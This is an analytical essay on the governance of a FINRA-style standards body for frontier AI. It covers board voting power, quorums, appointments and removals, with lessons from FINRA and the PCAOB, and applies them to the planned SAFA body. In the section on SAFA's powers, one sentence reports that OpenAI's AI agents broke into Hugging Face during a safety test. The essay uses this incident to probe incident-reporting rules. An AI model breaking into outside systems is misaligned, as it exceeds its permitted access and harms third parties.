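The index is based on every combination of blocs with enough votes to win. A bloc is critical to a winning combination if the others would lose without it. Each bloc's score is the number of times it is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all the blocs.

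A hypothetical 15-seat board needs eight votes to pass a decision. It has seven independents, four industry members, two open-source members and two government members, and each group votes as a bloc.

| Winning combination | Votes | Critical blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Independents, industry | 11 | Both |
| Independents, open-source | 9 | Both |
| Independents, government | 9 | Both |
| Independents, industry, open-source | 13 | Independents |
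| Independents, industry, government | 13 | Independents |
| Independents, open-source, government | 11 | Independents |
| Industry, open-source, government | 8 | All three |
| All four | 15 | None |

The independents are critical six times and each of the other blocs twice, which makes 12 in all. The independents therefore have half the voting power, and each other bloc has a sixth. Industry has twice as many seats as the open-source members but no more power, because either bloc can give the independents a majority.

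If one seat moves from industry to the independents, the independents have eight votes and can win alone. The other three blocs have seven votes between them and can't pass or block anything, so their power is zero.

That result depends on the independents voting together, which they should not do routinely. If seven independents vote separately while the other groups remain united, industry's share of the voting power doubles from a sixth to a third. With eight independents voting separately, industry's three members have 22 per cent of the voting power instead of none. Industry can gain as much from voting as a bloc as from extra seats, and four people with similar commercial interests will find it easier to vote together than seven independents with different backgrounds will.

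The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic. Open-source and industry members might often agree on lighter testing, while industry and government members might seldom agree on anything. The index also leaves out persuasion. An open-source member with no voting power could still change several votes by explaining how a rule would affect open models.

### Absences, recusals and casting votes

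A quorum is the number of members who must be present before a board can act. FINRA's *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote* sets the quorum at a majority of the board, including at least half of the public governors. Once there is a quorum, a majority of those present can decide. Six public governors and all ten industry governors could lawfully meet, and industry would outvote the public side ten to six. FINRA does not let absent governors vote by proxy.

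The next table uses the earlier board of 12 independents and ten industry members, where industry had a 34 per cent chance of passing a weak rule. Each row makes one change, and rules now pass by a majority of those voting.

| Change | Chance that a weak rule passes |
|---|---|
| One independent is absent | 69% |
| Three independents are absent | 100% |
| The chief executive has a vote and sides with industry | 72% |
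| An industry chair has a casting vote | 72% |
| An independent chair has a casting vote | 37% |

A single absence can therefore double industry's chances of passing a weak rule. The easiest remedy is to require a fixed share of the whole board rather than of the members present, so that a weak rule needs the same number of independ	votes however many members attend. Absences would then make strict rules harder to pass, so members who miss a meeting should have a few days to vote electronically.

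Another remedy is to count the quorum by group. FERC (2009) considered a rule for Texas RE, the regional reliability organisation, that required at least one representative from six of its eight segments. This rule prevents one or two segments from meeting alone, but any three can stop a vote by staying away. An AI board's quorum should require most of the independents but no particular number of industry members, so that industry cannot block a vote this way.

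A casting vote lets the chair break a tie. FINRA's by-laws give the chair no such power, so a tied proposal fails and the existing rules remain. That works when the existing rules are good, but a new body will have very few, and developers who want no rules would be happy with a tie. An odd number of voting members makes ties rare. If the board has a casting vote, an independent chair should hold it.

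Recusals can strengthen or weaken the independents. If one industry member steps aside on the 15-seat board, 14 people vote and eight votes are still needed. The other blocs can no longer win without the independents, whose share of the power rises from a half to seven-tenths. If three independents step aside instead, because they once worked for the company concerned, the independents and industry have four votes each. Industry's share of the power doubles to a third, the same as the independents'.

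Recused members should therefore not count towards the total, or their absence would have the same effect as a vote against. When a FINRA governor has an interest in one of its contracts, a majority of the governors without an interest can approve it, even if there are too few of them for a normal quorum. Decisions about a model's safety should also require a minimum number of voters, such as five independents, so that several recusals don't leave the decision to two people.

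The balance of the full board may not carry over to its committees. FINRA's by-laws require public members to outnumber industry members on any committee the board appoints to use its full powers. But the audit committee may have five governors with only two from the public side, one of whom must be the chair. The by-laws set no ratio for the finance committee, which advises on the budget and fees. An AI body whose critics will worry about its funding should apply the board's ratio to both its audit and finance committees.

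### Supermajorities and delay

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two-thirds. It protects minorities from having rules forced on them, which may persuade reluctant companies to join. But it protects the largest minority best, and a lone open-source member could not block anything. On a board of 12 independents and ten industry members, a two-thirds vote needs 15 people, so industry could block a rule that every independent supported.

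NERC's industry ballot shows how this can defeat even a regulator's order. According to FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010), FERC had told NERC to make grid companies identify which component limits each facility's capacity and, for critical facilities, how much capacity they would gain without that limit. FERC thought this would help operators run the grid safely. Some companies replied that it was a commercial matter unrelated to reliability.

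In November 2008 the draft standard won 70.01 per cent of the weighted vote, enough to pass. But some opponents had submitted comments, so NERC's rules required another ballot. In December support fell to 57.37 per cent and the draft failed. NERC started again without the disputed requirement, and its trustees approved that version in May 2010.

By then FERC had ordered NERC to change its procedure, because just over a third of the voters could stop NERC from meeting a legal duty. NERC and several trade associations objected that FERC wanted to dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC could propose a different solution if it worked equally well, but had to propose one. The special power that NERC's trustees finally used in 2024 came out of this dispute. A supermajority rule is much less dangerous when someone can override a deadlock, and a body without a supervisor could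 not count on that.

Requiring consensus can also delay standards without defeating them. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied this at the Internet Engineering Task Force in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). The task force's working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes, so a determined minority can hold up a standard for a long time. Simcoe used records from 1993 to 2003, when the internet changed from a mainly academic network into a commercial one. He compared the time each document took to reach publication with the mix of company and university participants in the group that wrote it.

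Standards took longer when more of the participants came from companies. Simcoe found no similar pattern in documents that the organisation published without endorsing as standards. A heavier workload should have slowed both kinds of document, so this suggests the delay came from conflict over who would gain from a standard. The comparison doesn't completely settle the cause, because companies may also have sent more people to the groups with the hardest problems. The standards that took longer were not necessarily worse.

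The finding is still a warning for frontier AI, where a single rule could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that securing democratic accountability often makes a body slower to respond. A board can reduce this slowdown by giving minorities a limited right to delay instead of a veto. For example, any two members could postpone a vote once, for 30 days, and require the staff to answer their objection in writing. This would have protected an open-source member better than a two-thirds rule, without letting industry block the decision.

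### Choosing a size and thresholds

A board of 13 voting members, nine independent and four from industry, would avoid most of these problems. The open-source and public-interest members would count among the nine because they have to pass the same independence screen. The chief executive would attend without a vote. Industry would have 31 per cent of the seats, just within ANSI's limit for safety standards. The nine independents could reach a two-thirds majority if they all voted together.

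If independents vote separately and side with industry a tenth of the time, as assumed earlier, a board of nine independents and four industry members would have a 5 per cent chance of passing a weak rule and a 95 per cent chance of passing a strict one. With seven independents and four industry members, which would fit Thomas's margin of three, the chances would be 15 and 85 per cent. The smaller board would be easier to fill, which matters when qualified independents are scarce. Eight independents and three industry members would do about as well as nine and four with two fewer people, but the companies would have one fewer seat.

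Different decisions need different thresholds, and accepting more risk should require more votes than accepting less. The designer should also decide what happens if no proposal gets enough votes. The thresholds below are for the 13-seat board, and votes are counted out of all members entitled to take part.

| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a danger to test for, or lowering the acceptable risk | 7, including at least 5 independents | The existing rule stays |
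| Dropping a danger, or raising the acceptable risk | 7, including at least 6 independents | The existing rule stays |
| Hearing a developer's appeal | 2 of a panel of 3 independents | The staff's decision stands |
| Approving the budget | 7, including at least 5 independents | Last year's budget continues, adjusted for inflation |
| Making an urgent temporary rule | 5 independents | No rule. If the vote succeeds, the rule expires after 60 days unless the full board confirms it |
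| Recommending a slowdown | 6 independents, with no industry votes | No recommendation, but the technical committee's warning is published |
| Changing the seats or voting rules | 9, plus the supervisor's approval | The existing arrangement stays |

The higher threshold for accepting more risk could keep a limit in place that turns out to be needlessly strict. The board should therefore review each limit every two years and publish the evidence for keeping it.

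FINRA's member firms also vote on changes to its by-laws. This is a broad check on the board because FINRA has more than 3,000 members. An AI body should leave out the member vote, because if it had only a dozen developers as members, seven of them could block any reduction in their own seats.

The body should also publish how each member voted. Two years of votes would be enough to replace the assumed 0.1 with a measured figure and to show whether the same one or two independents kept giving industry its majority.

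## Appointing, renewing and removing members

The independence screen rules out people with ties to developers but leaves a wide choice. A retired regulator who trusts the companies might pass it, and so might a scientist who resigned from one in protest. Whoever chooses between them can influence the board's decisions more than the rule that reserves seats for independents does.

Suppose someone who prefers light regulation fills the nine independent seats on the 13-seat board. Every appointee is honest and passes the screen, but each sides with industry three times in ten instead of one in ten. If a simple majority decides, the chance of passing a weak rule rises from 5 to 54 per cent, and the chance of passing a strict one falls from 95 to 46 per cent. Requiring six independent votes to loosen a limit would still block most attempts. But a new body has few limits to protect and would struggle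 to create new ones.

### Choosing the first board

Sitting members can help choose their successors, but a new body has none. Thomas wanted Congress either to name the first independent members in the statute or to set up a committee to select them. A government agency or the founding companies could also appoint them.

If the statute named the board members, the list would be public and nobody could quietly change it. But Congress might vote on the names before anyone had checked the candidates' finances, and the law would need a separate rule for replacing people who dropped out. The list might also be unlawful, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress may not appoint federal officers itself, and some lawyers argue that the directors of a private body with government powers are federal officers.

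If an agency makes the appointments, people know who is responsible for a bad one. In October 2002 the SEC chose the first chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress had just created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It picked William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, by three votes to two. Journalists then revealed that Webster had led the audit committee of a company accused of defrauding investors. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, had known about the role but had not told the other commissioners. Pitt and Webster both resigned within three weeks. If the SEC had published the candidates' declarations before the vote, Webster's role would probably have come out in time.

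The founding companies could appoint board members fastest, and without a statute they may be the only ones able to start the process. But they would be choosing their own examiners, and screening candidates wouldn't stop them from passing over every strict one. They should instead appoint a selection panel, commit in the founding documents to accept its choices, and give up the power to dismiss the panel.

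If Congress does pass a law, a mixed selection committee seems the best choice. Thomas would include representatives of industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. Congress could pick the committee by naming organisations instead of individuals. Nguyen and colleagues suggested a mix that would be suitable, although they proposed it for drafting the first blueprint of the whole body. They wanted a defence research institution, a civil-society technology organisation, a group that builds benchmarks, a measurement science group and a neutral convener, working with the companies and the government. They thought industry could fund and staff most of the work but could not supply the convener.

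If the committee has four groups, each candidate should need the support of three, so that no single group can block a candidate. The first terms should differ in length so that the seats do not all fall vacant together. For example, three independents could serve for two years, three for four and three for six, with the lengths drawn by lot.

### How Thomas would fill later vacancies

For later vacancies, Thomas proposes a nominating committee with an independent majority. The committee sends a candidate to the full board, where the candidate needs votes from a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor can veto the choice, but the appointment does not need its confirmation, so the supervisor cannot keep a seat empty by doing nothing. Members serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them.

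The nominating committee has much power because the board can vote only on the names the committee puts forward. Thomas does not say who would choose the committee. If the full board chose it by simple majority, four industry members and three friendly independents could choose every member. The board's independents should therefore choose the committee's independent members.

A supervisor that answers to the president could veto one candidate after another until it got someone it liked. The law should require written reasons for each veto and allow no more than two vetoes per vacancy.

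Terms of just over four years would outlast a presidential term, but most seats could still change hands during one. If the nine independents served five-year terms, about seven of their seats would come up in four years, compared with six for six-year terms and four for nine-year terms. However, someone appointed for their technical knowledge could be badly out of date by the end of nine years. Six years is a reasonable compromise because the supervisor can only reject candidates, not choose them.

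Letting only the board remove members protects them from the president but not from one another. If seven of the 13 votes were enough, the four industry members would need only three allies to remove a strict independent. Removing an independent should require a hearing, the votes of two-thirds of the other independents, and a reason listed in the by-laws, such as hiding a financial tie or missing half the meetings.

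### Members whom industry respects, or members it does not fear

Thomas believed that approval by both sides was the most reliable way to find independent members whom industry respects. A developer whose representatives voted for a member will find it harder to call that member biased after losing an appeal. Unions and employers choose arbitrators in a similar way, often by striking names from a shared list.

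An arbitrator, however, decides between two parties who both have a say in the appointment. The independent members of an AI board are supposed to stand up to industry, yet industry would help choose them. A candidate for the 13-seat board would need three of the four industry votes, so any two industry members could block anyone without having to show that the candidate was biased. They could easily block a scientist who had exposed an embarrassing flaw in a company's model, while a distinguished person who had never criticised a developer would probably be approved.

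Industry could not force an ally onto the board, because the independents have a veto too. The two sides might typically choose a capable person both can accept, which is a respectable result for one vacancy. But over ten years the strictest candidates would keep failing, and the milder ones who were appointed would vote on the next vacancies. Thomas gives no example of a board that uses this rule, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be.

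Vacant seats could also benefit industry. If three of the nine independent seats were vacant, a strict rule that needed seven votes could not pass without an industry member's vote. The law should therefore let departing members stay for up to six months, until their successors arrive. After that, the remaining independent members should choose the successor on their own.

Renewal would make the problem worse, because a member who wanted a second term would need industry's approval again and might be lenient with the companies as the vote approached. Limiting each independent member to a single six-year term removes that incentive.

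A limited right to object would keep most of the benefit of Thomas's rule. The nominating committee could propose three candidates for each seat, the industry members could strike one, and the independents would choose between the other two. Industry could block the candidate it trusted least, but not every candidate who worried it. With nine independents on six-year terms, the committee would need to find four or five qualified candidates a year, which may be difficult when so few experts pass the screen.

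### The president's power of removal

Thomas wanted removal decisions to stay with the board because of *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. Congress had allowed dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treated the FTC's work of writing binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court as executive power, which the president must control. Dozens of agencies have similar removal protections, which now look unlikely to survive. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, citing the central bank's distinct history. It did not decide whether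 the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

The PCAOB gives reason to doubt Thomas's argument that the board of a private non-profit would be safe from the president. Congress also set up the PCAOB as a private non-profit, but in a 2010 case both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Supreme Court treated its members as federal officers. The SEC appoints those members, whereas Thomas's board would mostly appoint its own members. A board's protection from the president is likely to be weaker if the government has more say over its appointments.

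### The limits on giving power to a private body

Keeping the government out creates the opposite legal problem. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not give a private body "unsupervised governmental authority" (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). A private body may draft, advise and assist, but a public agency must make the final decision. For example, in 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission set them.

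The doctrine's main test in 2026 concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress recognised the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority as a private regulator supervised by the FTC, and modelled the arrangement on the securities industry. Its board has four members from the industry and five from outside, according to the federal government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the original law in 2022 because the FTC could approve the Authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and the three appeals courts that have considered the new version all accept how the Authority makes rules.

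The courts disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's powers to investigate and punish because the FTC can review every penalty afresh. The Fifth Circuit ruled against them in June 2026 because the FTC's review comes only after the Authority has acted. In August the government asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case.

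Thomas's removal rule is meant to protect the board's independence, but under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning it might weaken the legal basis for the board's powers. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the court pointed out that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, while the FTC can do none of these things to the racing authority. Thomas's supervisor could enforce rules and punish the SRO, but it could not remove board members.

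The designers could copy the SEC's narrow power to remove FINRA's directors. The SEC must first hold a hearing and find serious misconduct, such as a deliberate breach of the law or an inexcusable failure to enforce the rules. A president might press a supervisor to invent misconduct, but the member could challenge the finding in court.

FINRA has so far survived a brokerage firm's challenge to its structure. The Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge in June 2025 (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025), and a federal judge dismissed most of the firm's claims in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). But a 2024 ruling in the same dispute found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision (Quinn Emanuel, *FINRA Under Fire*). An AI standards body would invite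 the same objection if it blocked a company's main product for months before any government official looked at the case.

In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (3 December 2026), Berry argued that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers. If the courts agreed, the president or an agency head would have to make the appointments, and a board could no longer choose its own members. A careful statute would prepare for this, perhaps by requiring the head of the supervisor to appoint from the nominating committee's list if a court struck down the normal procedure. A voluntary body without government powers would avoid both legal problems, but it could not compel anyone.

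### What happened to the audit regulator

The PCAOB's rules on membership are stricter than FINRA's. Its five members work full time. Only two may be, or have been, certified public accountants, and an accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years. Members may not take money from accounting firms, apart from fixed retirement payments. They may serve up to two five-year terms.

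The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its standards and budget. Congress let the SEC remove a member only for good cause, but the 2010 ruling ended that protection. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* describes how later SEC chairs replaced the board's leaders. In 2017 Jay Clayton used expired terms to install five new members. In 2021 Gary Gensler dismissed the chair, William Duhnke. In July 2025 Paul Atkins accepted the resignation of Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams. He had asked for it, according to a source quoted in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Ousts Erica Williams as PCAOB Chair*.

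On 30 January 2026 the SEC named four new members to the PCAOB. CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026) reports that Kara Stein lost her seat about nine months before her term ended, and Anthony Thompson lost his with more than a year and a half left. A third member, Christina Ho, had already announced her resignation. George Botic, who had been acting chair, stayed as a member.

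The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms. He retired in 2019, according to the PCAOB (2026), so he had been away from the firm longer than the law requires. The others came from the White House budget office, the regulator of credit unions and Ho's own staff.

The SEC also cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (2026) predicts that the new leaders will regulate more moderately and reflect more of the auditing profession's views. The SEC removed significant funds for recruitment and relocation, as the law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026) notes.

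By June, Logothetis planned to overhaul inspections of audit firms and a new quality control standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, left in July after 17 years (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*), although nothing shows that she left because of these changes. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). If an AI standards body had a consumer advocate, the law would need to stop the board from closing that office.

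The categories of seat stayed the same throughout. It is too early to say whether audits will get better or worse, and Atkins's supporters can argue that an elected government should be able to change a regulator's direction. But building a testing programme for frontier models takes years, and replacing the leaders every four years or so would make the work much harder.

The PCAOB's history supports limiting the supervisor's power to remove members, as Thomas wants, but that limit would not be enough by itself. Clayton could replace members without removing them because their terms had expired, and a large pay cut can discourage good candidates. An AI body should give every seat a fixed end date, with anyone who fills a vacancy serving only the rest of the term. It should also set members' pay by a formula that nobody can change during their terms.

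### How a board drifts

A board's composition can also drift, which is slower and easier to miss than the sudden, public change to the PCAOB's board. A member may start consulting for a cloud provider, her university may accept a large gift from one, or a frontier developer may buy her employer. Even if no member's ties change, replacements may come from an ever narrower set of firms. The body can also relabel people, as FINRA's predecessor did with William Heyman.

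The yearly audit of members' declarations should catch most new ties, and its published summary should include the number of independents who would still pass the entry screen. If only six of the nine would, the board is less independent than its seat count suggests. The body should also publish members' previous employers, so outsiders can see whether half of them now come from the same two companies.

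Voting records can help, but they need careful interpretation. Suppose a member who used to side with industry in 10 per cent of disputed votes does so in six out of 20 in one year. If her habits hadn't changed, she would reach six or more only about 1 per cent of the time. But with nine such members, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them will do so by luck. She may also have sided with industry more often because it had better arguments that year, so such a result justifies asking questions but not removing anyone.

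Every remedy for drift costs the board some expertise.

| Remedy | What it deals with | Cost in lost expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Annual disclosure, checked by an outside auditor | New jobs, grants and investments | Small, though some good candidates will not publish their finances |
| A single six-year term | Members who grow close to the companies or want industry's support for renewal | The board loses people who have learned the job |
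| A cooling-off period before service | Loyalty to a recent employer | The longer it lasts, the more out of date the newcomer's knowledge is |
| A cooling-off period after service | Favours to a possible future employer | Engineers in mid-career may refuse to serve |
| Outside review of decisions every two years | A whole board that has drifted together | Reviewers come from the same small group of experts and cannot join the board soon afterwards |

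The downside of term limits depends on how long new members take to learn the job. If they need the 18 months suggested in Roberts and Ziosi's study, they will spend a quarter of a six-year term learning but half of a three-year one, so short terms would waste much of a scarce expert's time. Departing members could advise their successors for a few months, without a vote.

A ban on working for a developer after leaving the board is the hardest remedy to get right, because developers may offer most of the jobs open to a safety engineer. Nguyen and colleagues wanted conflict rules that would make testing models a profession instead of a "waystation" to a job at a frontier company. That will be easier if the people affected can afford to wait, so the body could ban such jobs for a year and pay former members who have no other work. If three independent members leave every two years, and a good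 AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, this would cost at most about $1.5 million a year on average.

The outside reviewers should also check whether one year is a long enough cooling-off period before someone joins the board. If former employees still favour the companies they left, the board can lengthen the period, though this would exclude people who have worked on the latest models.

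## Applying the steps to the body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch date, a charter or any board members, and the most detailed reports date from late September. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the board yet, but they can use the reports to identify which documents to ask for and where the plan already looks weak.

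### How the plan arose

The companies first expected the government to take part. The White House considered the regulator described in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), then drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled.

Accounts of the reason differ slightly. Stan reported that the draft had too little support inside the administration. Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's September report, blamed public opposition from two chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both could be right, since officials who disliked the order could point to these objections. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards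 body*).

Li added that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If so, the body lacks a supervisor at least partly because of the administration's choice, and the companies can fairly say they asked for oversight and did not get it. But they may now prefer to work without it. An outsider should ask whether they would accept a supervisor if Congress created one.

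The three companies began their private discussions before Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

Little is publicly known about the planned body. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details of the body's name, launch date, functions and possible leaders all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its 24 September article. These people may be describing the plan they want rather than the one the companies will approve.

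Even the confirmed similarity to FINRA is limited, because SAFA would lack FINRA's supervisor and no law would require anyone to join. Until the founders publish the balance of seats, "modelled on FINRA" could mean little more than that companies fund the body and follow its rules.

### Powers

According to Li, SAFA would have four main jobs: supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turning developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices, and deciding who qualifies as an independent auditor. SAFA would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and this may matter more than any of the four.

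The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing office. CAISI already runs some tests, but some members doubted that it had the resources and wanted to add tests of their own. Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

OpenAI also supports Appia, a separate project to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. It describes the project in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The founders should say whether SAFA's auditors would use Appia's criteria or new ones, because a developer that could choose between the two sets would have a reason to pick the easier one.

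Developers will probably pay their own auditors. If they also help decide who qualifies, they will have two ways to avoid a strict auditor. Only independent board members should approve the qualifications for auditors or remove an auditor from the list.

A supervisor would be the best choice to set the benchmarks that define "frontier", but SAFA doesn't have one. The next best option would be for independent members to set them using published advice from outside scientists, with no industry votes.

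An outsider should ask for a list of every decision SAFA will make and who will make each one. They could also ask what happens when a model fails. Even if SAFA cannot stop the release, it could publish the failure, which is probably the strongest penalty available to a voluntary body. If the developer could keep the result secret and release the model anyway, the test would protect nobody outside the company.

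During a safety test this year, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing open models. The founders could check their draft reporting rules by showing how the rules would have applied to this incident. They could say whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in and within how many hours, who would have told Hugging Face, and whether the public would have learned of it. A rule that lets the developer decide whether an incident is serious enough to report would be weak in the cases where reporting is embarrassing.

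### Independent members and the people under consideration

The reports name possible leaders but no ordinary board members. Li wrote that some of the people in the table had not been formally approached, and the companies may have dropped others since. The list shows the kind of person the working group had in mind, but nobody on it has publicly accepted a role.

| Person | Possible role | Relevant background | What to ask |
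|---|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Chief executive | White House AI adviser until June 2026; earlier a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Does he still have a share in any of the firm's funds? |
| Arati Prabhakar | Chief executive or chair | Directed the White House science office under President Biden | Has she advised or invested in AI companies since? |
| Condoleezza Rice | Chief executive or chair | Former secretary of state; co-founded a consultancy | Which AI companies are among its clients? |
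| David Friedberg | Chief executive or chair | Entrepreneur and venture investor | Which developers or suppliers does he own part of? |
| Beth Barnes | Scientific adviser | Founder and head of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models | Would METR seek SAFA's approval as an auditor? |
| Paul Christiano | Scientific adviser | On the board of the OpenAI Foundation; adviser to CAISI | Would he leave the foundation's board? |

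Krishnan is the only person linked to a particular leadership job. The three companies had contacted him about becoming chief executive, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

Christiano would fail the independence screen for a board seat while he helps run the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Barnes's difficulty is that METR needs developers' permission to test unreleased models and, as an auditor, could gain from the standards she helped write. Both know as much about testing frontier models as almost anyone, which shows how hard it is to find experts with no ties. Advisers without a vote do not need to pass the same screen as board members, but SAFA should then have several with different ties and publish their recommendations.

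The four possible leaders come mainly from government, diplomacy and investment. They are closer to the experienced overseers Thomas prefers than to Hassabis's Turing Award winners. That would be reasonable if the rest of the board included strong scientists, but nobody has said whether it will. Before the chair and chief executive take office, an outsider should ask for their declarations of interest and for SAFA's definition of "independent".

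### Open-source developers and Meta

Li reported that Meta and many open-source developers would fall outside SAFA's first evaluations, although its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. No company has confirmed this.

The exemption would save a small laboratory the cost of testing. But some people in the industry fear that SAFA will create a barrier to entry, and that open-source developers will struggle to take part in writing its standards. A developer could spend two years below the threshold, cross it with one good model, and then face a complete set of rules written by three companies that keep their best models closed. Those rules might require staged access or the ability to withdraw a model, which an open-weight developer cannot offer.

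It is unclear how much the founders are responsible for Meta's absence. Zuckerberg opposed the government's plan, and Meta objects to any review before release, so it might have refused an invitation. If so, that would weaken the complaint that the founders shut out a rival. It would not justify leaving out the many smaller developers who have taken no position, or who want to take part but cannot get into the meetings.

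The first evaluations would cover the companies most willing to undergo them, which also creates a safety problem. People could easily take a SAFA pass to mean that SAFA has checked the whole frontier, even though a capable open model from Meta or a Chinese laboratory had received no comparable test. SAFA should publish a list of the highly capable models it has not examined, with the reason for each.

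None of the reports mentions an open-source seat, although Hassabis named open-source representatives in his essay. The founders should say whether the seat is still planned, who will choose the person, and whether that person will arrive before the board adopts its first benchmarks. If SAFA wants to adopt rules before the open-source member arrives, those rules could expire after a year unless the board approves them again with that member present. Developers below the threshold should also be able to comment on drafts without paying for membership.

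### Industry seats and the numbers

The working group had not settled who could join SAFA or on what terms, and no report gives the number of board seats. The three founders will almost certainly each want a seat. The effect will depend on how many independent members the board has.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that industry members vote together and each independent sides with them a tenth of the time. With four independents and three founders, the board would have a 34 per cent chance of passing a weak rule that industry wanted and a 66 per cent chance of passing a strict one that it opposed. With six independents, the chances would be 11 and 89 per cent. Both boards have an independent majority, so an outsider would learn very little from a promise of one.

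If four more developers each received a seat on the larger board, industry would have seven votes to the independents' six. The charter should therefore limit industry to a third of the seats however many companies join, and the founders should commit to a date for replacing company seats with elected ones.

The founders' interests partly overlap because Google owns part of Anthropic and all three share an interest in rules that suit closed models. An outsider should ask for the voting rules as well as the seat count, and check whether a founder can veto changes to the charter, since it could use that veto to keep its seat permanently.

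### Public seats and appointments

The reports mention no seat for consumers, workers or the wider public. Without a supervisor, SAFA needs at least one public-interest member with a vote on its list of dangers and its risk limit. The founders might have trouble filling that seat. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), was written before SAFA's details emerged, but a group that signed it might reasonably fear that taking a seat would make company rules look like public ones. Such groups would find it easier to accept funding for an independent consumer advocate, guaranteed for several years.

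Appointments may be the weakest part of the plan. The working group appears to be looking for a chief executive and a chair before anyone has described the board. In most non-profits, the board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. If the companies choose the leaders first, those leaders may help choose their own supervisors. The independent members could correct this by voting on whether to keep the chief executive and the chair within six months of joining the board.

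The by-laws will show who has the final say. In many American business associations, the member companies elect the directors and can remove them, so an independent director who annoyed the members could soon lose the seat. SAFA's by-laws should not let the companies remove independent directors or cut their pay. Outsiders should also ask who sits in the working group, since it is making the first appointments and the public does not know most of its members' names.

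### The Frontier Model Forum as a precedent

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launched an earlier industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Microsoft in July 2023. According to Silicon Republic, it was meant to let companies regulate themselves while they waited for government rules. It was open to any organisation building advanced AI systems, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's operating board. At launch, the founders promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide strategy. The advisers would have had no vote, so the companies would have kept control however good their advice was. Before trusting a similar promise from SAFA, an outsider should ask who the Forum's outside advisers were, how often they met, and whether their advice ever changed a decision.

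The Frontier Model Forum has done useful work. It helped create a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, published technical reports on how developers assess dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This work fits the aims in its *Our mission*, which include identifying good practices and supporting standards. None of it required a company to delay a model or accept an unfavorable assessment.

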